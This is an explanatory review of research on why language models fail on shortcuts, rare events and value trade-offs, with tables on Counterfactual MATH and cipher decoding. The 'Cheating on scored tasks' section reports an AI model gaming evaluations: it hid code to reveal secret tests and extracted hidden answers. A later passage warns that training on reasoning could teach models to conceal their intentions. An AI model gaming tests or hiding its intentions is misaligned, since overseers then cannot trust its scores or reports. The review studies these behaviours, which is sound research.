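# Whether language model failures on rare events and value trade-offs come from training or from fundamental limits

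## The failures and the two explanations of them

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, as do agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. These models handle most ordinary requests well, but some of their failures follow a pattern. They take shortcuts, relying on clues that usually, but not always, go with the right answer. They do worse on rare cases, and they are inconsistent when two values call for different answers.

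Researchers disagree about why language models fail on rare events and value trade-offs. Some blame data, rewards and grading that developers could have chosen differently. Others point to limits on what any learner, or any process for instilling values, can achieve. The answer affects which fixes are worth trying, because developers can correct a bad reward but can't overcome a limit proved by a theorem whose premises hold.

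### How developers train a model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues any passage in the way its training text makes likely. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model with examples, feedback and rewards until it behaves like an assistant. People cannot score every output produced in this stage, so developers often train a reward model on human judgements to score outputs for them.

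Some developers also publish a specification, a written account of how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's specification as a target, not as a claim that its models already meet it. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the aim as a model that is exceptionally helpful while also honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of training. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates how closely models follow such documents, notes that significant gaps remain.

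### What the failures look like

In February 2026 a question spread across social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Opper AI then tested 53 models, and five answered correctly across repeated trials. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount the episode and investigate its cause. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Six favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car pushed every model towards driving, but by a roughly constant amount, which a short distance could outweigh.

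A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives as examples biases and artefacts in the data, which a model may use instead of meaning. Short distance is plausibly a shortcut, since it is a good reason to walk for most errands. Li and colleagues measured behaviour but not training data, so the origin of the models' reliance on distance is inferred.

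A model that correctly answers "drive" may have accounted for the need to have the car there, or it may default to driving for questions of this form. To test which, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in essentially every trial where the requirement applied. It also chose the same cautious option in 18% of trials where the requirement was gone, compared with 10% for human raters.

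An agent can miss a rare event when a tool that nearly always works returns a result in the proper format but with the wrong content, such as an out-of-date figure or a list with an entry missing. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, such as travel booking and trading, and inserted a single fault in most of the 1,920 trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates detection, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault, though some of those trials contained genuine errors of the simulated environment. Prompting the agents to check each result made no difference.

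Kraishan did not vary how often the faults occurred, so the experiment shows that agents often miss a silent one-off fault, but not whether rarity itself is the cause. The agents seem to respond to the error message rather than to what the tool returned, which is itself a kind of shortcut, so the failures overlap.

A value trade-off is a case in which two things the model should respect call for different answers. Suppose a user must present to the board in 30 minutes and wants a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. A model that complies helps the user mislead the board, but one that refuses or loads the paragraph with warnings disregards a clear and urgent request. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated this request and more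 than 300,000 others by pairing conflicting values, then collected answers from twelve models. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

Divergence between models from different companies is not necessarily an error, because their developers may want different things. Differing aims are a less likely explanation for disagreement among the five OpenAI models in the sample, which share one specification. Zhang and colleagues still found 26,295 distinct scenarios on which those five disagreed strongly. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often models diverge in ordinary use.

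### Rare in which sense

The phrase "rare event" covers three different things, and arguments about one do not automatically carry over to another.

Some facts are rare in the training data. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. Models seldom make this mistake about Einstein, whose birthday appears in many places, but a less famous person's birthday may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary.

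An event can also be rare in the situations a model encounters, like the faulty tool result. Written text contains many error messages and reports of broken software, so an agent may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of a fault that it encounters once a year. Conversely, users may ask every day about a fact that appears only once in the training data.

Finally, an output can be rare among everything a model produces. An assistant that gives a dangerous instruction once in a million replies will pass almost any test of ordinary size, but will still give that instruction about a hundred times in a hundred million.

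All three senses raise a problem of coverage, the share of relevant situations that training or testing has sampled. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small open-weight models repeat a routine tool call and set the call to fail at rates from one in five down to one in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, one in 1,000 and below, random sampling produced no failures, so Mao had to force them in a second experiment. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

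### Artefacts, limits and unsettled questions

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep producing hallucinations, or confident falsehoods, because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination, faulty reasoning and several other failures are "not transient artifacts of optimization or data curation" but result from barriers imposed by computability, information theory and learnability.

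Weighing claims of this sort requires separate terms for separate causes:

- A *training artefact* is a failure that a different, affordable choice of data, reward or grading would remove.
- A *resource limit* is a failure that shrinks with more data, parameters, computation or human time but does not vanish at finite cost.
- A *fundamental limit* is a failure that every system must show, whatever its training, if stated premises hold.
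- An *unsettled target* exists where people have not agreed what the right answer is, so that a model has nothing fixed to miss.

A biased coin illustrates the difference between training artefacts and fundamental limits. If the coin lands tails 70% of the time, a predictor that always guesses heads is wrong on 70% of flips. Simply guessing tails every time would lower the error to 30%, which is the limit, so the other 40 percentage points are a training artefact.

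Suppose a predictor has to learn which way the coin leans from ten flips. If it then always predicts the side that came up more often, choosing at random after a tie, it will settle on heads about one time in ten. Its expected error is therefore about 34%, which is the best predictor's 30% plus four points caused by too little data. Those four points are a resource limit. With a hundred flips, the chance of settling on the wrong side drops below one in 10,000, though no finite number of flips brings it to zero.

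No predictor can have an expected error below 50% on a fair coin if the flips are independent, the predictor has no information about the toss, and it must call heads or tails. This is a fundamental limit under those premises, and so is the last 30% of error on the biased coin.

Language models do not have known odds, so it is harder to tell whether their failures come from training or from a fundamental limit. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, and Kalai and colleagues got similar results from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spells out the word and correctly counts one. A mistake shared by several companies' models is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because developers tend to train and grade their models in similar ways.

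OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec, and these belong in different categories. Training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, which is an artefact if the company can afford to correct it. Real use contains a long tail of unusual situations that no training process fully covers, which is a resource limit to the extent that wider coverage reduces the failures. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong elsewhere. This is the shortcut problem, and how to classify it depends on whether data the company could afford would have distinguished the intended reason from the unintended one.

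None of this applies straightforwardly where people disagree about what the model should do. OpenAI writes that models often work in areas where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". A developer can still decide how the model should respond. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) directs the model to answer questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. It also directs the model to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI wants the model to be polite without telling white lies. A model that tells a white lie therefore fails by OpenAI's standard, though a user who puts kindness first might have preferred the lie.

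Written rules also leave room for dispute. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the complete OpenAI specification and asked them to judge whether particular answers complied with it. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of the disagreement may be judge error, but Zhang and colleagues attribute much of it to different interpretations of the principles. Test designers can avoid this problem by keeping only cases on which people agree, which a deployed assistant cannot do. For their test, Li and colleagues required at least four of five human raters to agree on the right action, and 100 of their 141 candidate scenarios passed this and their other checks.

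### Testing a claimed limit

Mathematical arguments for a limit usually prove a lower bound, an amount below which an error or loss cannot fall under stated assumptions. Even a valid proof may explain little of what users see, and three questions help establish how much it explains.

A limit may apply to every instance or only to some. The limit on predicting a fair coin applies to every flip. Many theorems are worst-case results, which show that some hard instance exists but not that typical instances are hard. Mohsin and colleagues' proof that every model must fail on at least one input is a worst-case result.

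Unavoidable error can be small. A coin that lands tails 999 times in 1,000 is still unpredictable in principle, but the best predictor is wrong on only 0.1% of flips. The size of the unavoidable error also determines how much of a failure it explains. If a predictor is wrong on 70% of flips and the lowest possible error rate is 30%, unavoidable error accounts for 30 percentage points and some other cause must account for the remaining 40.

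A proven limit may no longer apply if a developer can change one of its premises. The bound on hallucination that Kalai and colleagues prove, for instance, applies only to calibrated models, roughly those that assign probabilities matching how often things occur in the training text. In the fair coin example, the obvious premise to change is that the predictor must guess. A predictor that may abstain, either by declining to answer or by answering "I don't know", can go through any number of flips without a wrong guess.

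Whether a predictor learns to abstain depends on the scoring. If a correct call earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns half a point per flip on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong call loses nine points, guessing on a fair coin loses four points per flip on average, so abstaining is the better policy. The coin is equally unpredictable under both rules, so the guessing was a result of the scoring. However, a predictor that abstains on every flip gives up the correct calls it would have made by guessing.

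## Shortcut learning and the argument that outcome rewards produce it

Suppose a developer trains a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. In 990 of the 1,000 training reviews, the positive ones contain a date and the negative ones do not. The other ten follow the opposite pattern. The model could learn to recognise praise and complaint, or to look for a date, which gives the right answer for 99% of the training reviews.

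Training lowers the model's average loss over all training items. For a task like this, the loss on an item is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.693. If it looks for a date and gives the matching answer a probability of 99%, its average loss falls to 0.056. The date rule removes 92% of the loss, so learning to read the reviews could remove only the other 8%.

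Learning the date rule also slows the learning of anything else. Suppose a simple classifier has one weight for the date and another for the review's actual sentiment. Each training step changes the sentiment weight in proportion to the total probability that the classifier gives to wrong answers across all the reviews. At the start that total is 500. After the classifier has learned the date rule, the 990 ordinary reviews contribute 0.01 each and the ten exceptions 0.99 each, for a total of 19.8. Training still increases the sentiment weight, but at about 4% of the original rate. A large model may also eliminate the remaining loss by memorising the ten exceptions, which leaves the date rule in place for every new review.

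The ten exceptions are rare events in the training data, so a shortcut is one way that rarity in training leads to failure. Exceptions like these may be more common in use. If half of the reviews that users submit break the pattern, the date rule gets half of the submitted reviews wrong, even though it would score 99% on a test drawn from the same source as the training data.

### Evidence from reading comprehension and fine-tuning

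Some of the best-known early examples of shortcut learning come from extractive reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by copying words from a passage. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how models find words that appear in both the question and the passage, then copy an answer from nearby. Researchers found a similar shortcut in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where models treated shared words as a sign that it did.

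Recent experiments plant a shortcut in the training data so that its frequency is known. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) gave two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, further training (fine-tuning) to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and varied the share of training sentences altered this way. With no planted shortcut, Llama classified 93.2% of unaltered test sentences correctly. When 99% of the training sentences carried the shortcut, its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell to 49.0%, about what guessing would give. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

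A shortcut can do damage even when it is not nearly universal in the training data. When 90% of training sentences were altered, Llama did 14.4 percentage points better on test sentences with the capitalisation cue than on those without it. The effect also depended on the kind of shortcut. Singh tried labelling positive sentences "Speaker 1" and negative ones "Speaker 2", and Gemma still classified 84.2% of unlabelled sentences correctly after training with the labels on 99% of examples. The speaker label was easy to detect in the model's internal activity, so a model can represent a cue without depending on it heavily.

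One of Singh's runs suggests that models memorise exceptions, though Singh did not test for this directly. Llama misclassified only seven of 10,000 training sentences, even though about 100 of them lacked the capitalisation cue. In a comparable run, Llama classified 69.6% of new unaltered sentences correctly, so a model with no memory of its training sentences would have made about 30 errors on the 100 without the cue. Accuracy was 49.0% in the earlier experiment with the same share of altered sentences, which shows that the loss of accuracy varies considerably with the training set-up.

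In *LoRA Users Beware* (2025), Mateos Salles, Sekhsaria and others planted tokens (single words and other short pieces of text) in training data. Mateos Salles extended the work in a thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (2026). Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In one test, Mateos Salles inserted a date into the training texts of only one class, then added a date to all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 98.7% of them to the class that had carried the date in training. When the other class had carried the date instead, the model assigned 98.0% of the test texts to that class. Web data can contain such cues by accident, for example as leftover HTML.

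Longer training reduced the reliance on planted tokens but did not eliminate it. Mateos Salles measured the gap between accuracy on test reviews that contained the tokens and accuracy on clean ones. A model with 22 million parameters and the fewest added weights had a gap of 20.1 percentage points after 500 training steps, 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. In these runs, half of the reviews in the affected class contained planted tokens, which amounted to 10% of the length of each altered review.

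The results on model size are less consistent. After 500 steps under the same conditions, the gap was 8.6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and about one point for Llama 3 with 8 billion. But a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points after 7,500 steps. Small gaps are also hard to interpret. A model that classifies 95% of clean reviews correctly can gain at most five points from a planted token, however much it relies on that token. Adding a misleading token, as in the date test, is a better check.

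Song and colleagues surveyed research on shortcuts that models pick up from examples in a prompt, with no change to the weights. They report that many studies found larger models used shortcuts no less than smaller ones, and that some found larger models more prone to them. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from such examples, including misleading patterns. The survey dates from 2024, before the current generation of models.

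### Cheating on scored tasks

A model that classifies reviews by date has learned the wrong rule for the task, but a capable agent may instead get a high score by bypassing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

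The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so the suite cannot support the higher estimates. METR did find more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the cheating rate.

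The evaluation measured what the model did after training, so it cannot establish what made the model cheat. It does show that a model can get a high score based on results either by doing the task honestly or by cheating. If developers use such a score as a reward, successful cheating earns as much as honest work.

### The argument from outcome rewards

An outcome reward depends only on a model's final answer. Developers use outcome rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that outcome rewards favour shortcuts, and that more data of the same kind will not correct the problem.

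They divide the content of a problem into three parts. The causal feature, C, is the logical structure needed to work out the answer. The shortcut is S, and the rest is noise. The argument then rests on two premises:

- *In the training data, the causal feature adds nothing once the shortcut is known.* In symbols, R ⊥ C | S, where R is the reward and ⊥ means "is independent of". This would hold for the film reviews if every one of the 1,000 fitted the date pattern.
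- *The shortcut is much easier to learn.* Chen and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of examples that a model with random starting weights needs to learn the feature.

If both hold, a model can earn nearly the full reward while retaining no information about the causal feature beyond what the shortcut provides. Chen and colleagues argue that training will favour this solution because gradient-based methods tend to settle on what is easier to learn. They represent that tendency with a formula that trades reward against how much information a model keeps about its input, and acknowledge that the formula is a stand-in for the loss developers actually use. The theorem therefore shows that a shortcut solution exists and gives a reason to expect it, but does not prove that every training run must end there.

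A separate theorem gives a lower bound on error. Let η be the share of reasoning problems on which the shortcut agrees with the correct reasoning, which Chen and colleagues call semantic coverage. Let δ be the smallest average loss that a model relying on the shortcut can have on the rest. Out-of-distribution risk, meaning expected loss on problems that differ from the training data, then satisfies

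risk ≥ (1 − η)δ.

Total risk is η times the average loss where the shortcut works, plus 1 − η times the average loss where it fails. The first average cannot be negative and the second is at least δ, so the total risk is at least (1 − η)δ.

Suppose the shortcut works on 60% of problems, so η = 0.6, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0. If the shortcut always gives the wrong answer on the other 40%, then δ = 1 and the risk is at least 0.4, or four wrong answers in ten. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so adding a million reviews that all fit the date pattern would leave η at 0.6 and the minimum risk at 0.4. Data that covered new kinds of problem and raised η to 0.9 would lower the minimum to 0.1.

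### The experiment with altered arithmetic

To test their account, Chen and colleagues built Counterfactual MATH from 500 problems in MATH, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. They removed the problems that could not be solved, leaving 472. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each one with an explicit change to a rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. A model that applies the usual rules out of habit is taking the shortcut instead of reasoning causally from the rule in the prompt.

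The experiment compared outcome rewards with process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step of a solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Supervision | Usual rules | Altered rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | process | 69.9 | 58.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 | 35.6 |
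| Qwen2.5-7B | process | 81.1 | 73.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | process | 47.8 | 36.8 | 11.0 |

Process supervision barely changed accuracy under the usual rules but raised it by 15 to 30 points under the altered ones. Some models trained on outcomes restated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one. Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the causal feature from the internal activity of two of the models. After outcome training, these classifiers did little better than chance at every layer, but after process supervision, their accuracy rose in the deeper layers. Each of those results comes from a single run.

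The difference between the two kinds of supervision is large and appears in all three models, but it does not test the bound. Chen and colleagues did not measure η or δ, so we cannot calculate a predicted error to compare with the observed one. The models had also learned the usual order of operations in pretraining, before any outcome reward. The comparison does not include the models as they were before either kind of supervision, so it cannot show how much of their reliance on old rules came from outcome rewards and how much was already there.

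Chen and colleagues take the larger Qwen model's wider gap with outcome rewards as a sign that size alone does not help, but that model still solved more of the altered problems than the smaller one, 43.6% against 38.1%. Its gap was wider because it led by even more on the ordinary problems. With process supervision, the larger model had the smaller gap. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and they note that they have not tested models with more than 100 billion parameters.

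### Whether the premises hold

The independence premise fails if the training data contain any exceptions. In the film-review data, someone who knows whether a review contains a date can still learn something by reading it, because the date gives the wrong answer in ten cases. Sample size then matters again, because a million reviews drawn in the same way would contain 10,000 exceptions, which are much harder to memorise than ten.

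Chen and colleagues allow for independence that holds only approximately, and Singh's results suggest that such cases matter in practice. Llama's accuracy collapsed even though one training sentence in a hundred lacked the capitalisation cue. A model trained on data with exceptions can therefore still fail, though failure is no longer guaranteed. The exceptions' weight in the loss also matters, and developers can change it. If each of the ten film-review exceptions counted 99 times, they would weigh as much as the other 990 reviews together, and looking for a date would be no better than guessing. But the developer would have to know which reviews are the exceptions.

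The premise that shortcuts are easier to learn is plausible in many cases, but it depends on the model and the shortcut. Chen and colleagues define difficulty for a model that starts from random weights, whereas reinforcement learning normally starts from a pretrained model with substantial language and arithmetic ability. For such a model, classifying the sentiment of a review may be about as easy as detecting a speaker label. That would fit Gemma's modest losses in Singh's experiment. Chen and colleagues accept that their conclusion weakens when the shortcut is hard to learn or the real reasoning is simple.

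The proof of the lower bound also assumes that the model's prediction is a function of the shortcut, so the bound applies only to a model that already relies on one. A model that had learned the causal feature from the same data could make no errors on the new problems, even with η still at 0.6. The bound is correct under its assumption but adds little to it, since a model that follows a shortcut will be wrong wherever the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

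In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues describe a case where outcome rewards do not produce a shortcut. They studied a puzzle made of two separate chains of linked points. The model starts at one point and has to name the end of its chain, and it receives a reward only for the final answer. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every such puzzle in a single step, but it can if it writes down intermediate points.

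Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer model learns to follow the chain link by link if enough training puzzles start near the chain's end. The learned method then works on longer chains than the model saw in training. If these easy puzzles are too rare, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow. The result shows that the training data can determine whether an outcome reward leads to step-by-step reasoning. It does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because no one-step shortcut can solve this puzzle reliably.

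Chen and colleagues prove in their third theorem that if a shortcut cannot generate valid intermediate steps, then no solution that is optimal under process supervision relies on it. Changing the reward in this way removes the shortcut, so the failure is not a fundamental limit on language models. Chen and colleagues deny that it is "a mere artifact of insufficient data", and they are right that more of the same data need not help, but different data or a different reward would. Their argument is best read as a diagnosis of outcome rewards applied to data with too few exceptions. Where developers can use either remedy, the failure is a training artefact.

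### What process supervision costs

Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution, has a good record in mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on supervising AI, summarises a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues in which it clearly outperformed outcome feedback. In that study, people labelled each step as correct or incorrect, which is expensive. It is not yet known whether the advantage carries over to medicine or law, where it is often less clear what counts as an error.

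Theoretical results differ on how much step labels reduce the number of training examples needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a ratio between the examples needed for outcome supervision and for process supervision that grows like n/ln n for a solution with n steps. Outcome supervision would then need about 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The two results are compatible because n/ln n grows more slowly than n, which is itself a polynomial factor.

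Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume that the training data adequately cover the situations that matter. Data in which a shortcut always works do not meet that assumption in any useful sense, because they lack cases where the shortcut fails. Their theorem so gives no assurance in the setting Chen and colleagues describe. It does suggest that outcome rewards can work well when developers have collected those cases.

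A cheaper way to obtain step labels is to train a model to check the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker trained without step labels. The checker reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It is rewarded only for that last prediction. Because checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, it also gets better at checking steps.

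After training on 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter checker scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. A small model trained on few labels can therefore check mathematical steps well, though imperfectly. Step checking is much weaker for agents. On a test of finding the first mistake in an agent's sequence of actions, the same training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

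The checker can also learn a shortcut. Fan and colleagues prove that the checker's written reasoning must contain a minimum amount of information about the steps. This minimum equals the uncertainty about the outcome before the checker reasons, minus one amount for errors in its verdicts and another for cases where the steps do not settle the outcome. If some superficial feature of a solution predicts the outcome 99% of the time, the initial uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits. A checker that relied on that feature would be wrong 1% of the time, so the amount subtracted for its errors would also be about 0.08 bits. The minimum would then be zero, and the checker could do well without examining any steps.

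The theorem on process supervision assumes that shortcuts fail the check on intermediate steps, but some may pass if the checker is imperfect. Chen and colleagues respond that the checker does not need to be perfect as long as its blind spots differ from those of the model it supervises. They offer this as a remark and do not test it.

Suppose a checker misses 20% of invalid steps. If its misses are independent, a solution with five invalid steps passes about once in 3,000 attempts. If it always misses the same kind of mistake, a solution with only that kind of mistake passes every time, and reinforcement learning will make such solutions more common. The checker and the model being trained may well share blind spots when developers build both from similar data. Using several different checkers would reduce the risk but cost more. For tasks where checkers improve with more data and labour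 but still miss some errors, the remaining shortcut problem is a resource limit.

Rewarding steps may have another drawback when the steps are the model's private reasoning. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. A developer can reward the steps of a submitted proof without training on that reasoning. Penalising an agent whenever its reasoning mentions cheating is riskier, because the agent may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

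## Facts and patterns that are rare in the training data

A shortcut can survive training when the cases that would expose it are rare. Rarity also causes errors that don't involve a shortcut, because a model has seen few or no examples of what it needs. This matters more for facts a model cannot work out, such as a stranger's birthday, than for unusual grammatical patterns, which it can work out from more common ones.

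### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Decoding takes the same steps for every message and every shift, so a person who can decode one message can decode any other. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that pretraining on next-word prediction, also called autoregression, would affect how well language models do even tasks like this, which have nothing to do with prediction. They expected models to do worse on tasks that seldom appear in text and when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words. They expected unlikely inputs to lower accuracy too, but by less.

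They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and made each one less likely in two steps. Replacing some words with improbable ones gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling the words then gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested.

| Task | What varies | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
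|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in a shift cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |

Some of GPT-4's wrong answers were fluent English. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers and which is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

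McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of unlikely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a message in a shift cipher, so the second factor would make no difference to a perfect decoder. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect. If that estimate favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times more likely as English, the product of the two factors is five times higher for the wrong sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it actually does.

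They argue that unlikely answers are harder for models to produce, not impossible. They mostly used plain prompts, and they acknowledge that better ones would raise accuracy. The formula suggests why more careful work should help. If step-by-step decoding favoured the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1, that sentence would still beat a rival 100 times more likely as English.

### What remains in reasoning models

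In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. On the shift cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 in the GPT-4 results above.

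o1 had less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models did. Earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, whereas o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On shift ciphers, it decoded likely sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but when the sentences were less likely, it did worse with a shift of 12, which is rarer. It also used far more reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, so rarity could increase computation even where it barely affected accuracy.

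McCoy and colleagues suggest giving models components that do not rely on probability, such as a tool that runs Python code. A few lines of code decode unlikely sentences as reliably as likely ones, so the failure on ciphers is not a fundamental limit.

No one appears to have published a rerun of these tests on newer reasoning models, but related experiments show a similar bias towards familiar text. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded natural text more accurately than random text at a shift of 12. In one example with a shift of three, it decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo", which GPT-4o replaced with an English word. *Rashid* (2026) describes a harder test, in which GPT-5.1 had to decipher text without knowing the cipher or the original language. The model consistently guessed English when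 the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. English is a sensible first guess for internet text, so the model's mistake was keeping that guess when it did not fit.

The largest recent gap between performance on common and rare patterns comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 problems in five esoteric languages, which are designed as puzzles or jokes. One of them, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub lists between 340 and 60,000 times fewer projects for these languages than for Python. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript, but the best result in an esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 after up to five attempts with error messages from the interpreter. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels in the esoteric languages, even though the prompts included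 documentation for the language. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

Rarity cannot fully explain the low scores, because these languages are also hard by design. The scores also don't closely follow the number of GitHub projects in each language. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, but solved no problems in Whitespace, which has 125. A cleaner test would use a language that is rare but otherwise as easy as Python. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which Sharma and Chopra discuss, comes closer to this by using languages derived from Python. In one of them, Pyth, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. A model seems to learn a rare language more easily when it resembles a common one.

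### Learning a rare pattern from common ones

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", with a singular article before a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) used this construction to test whether a model needs examples of a pattern to learn it. They trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person might encounter. The construction appeared 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of the utterances.

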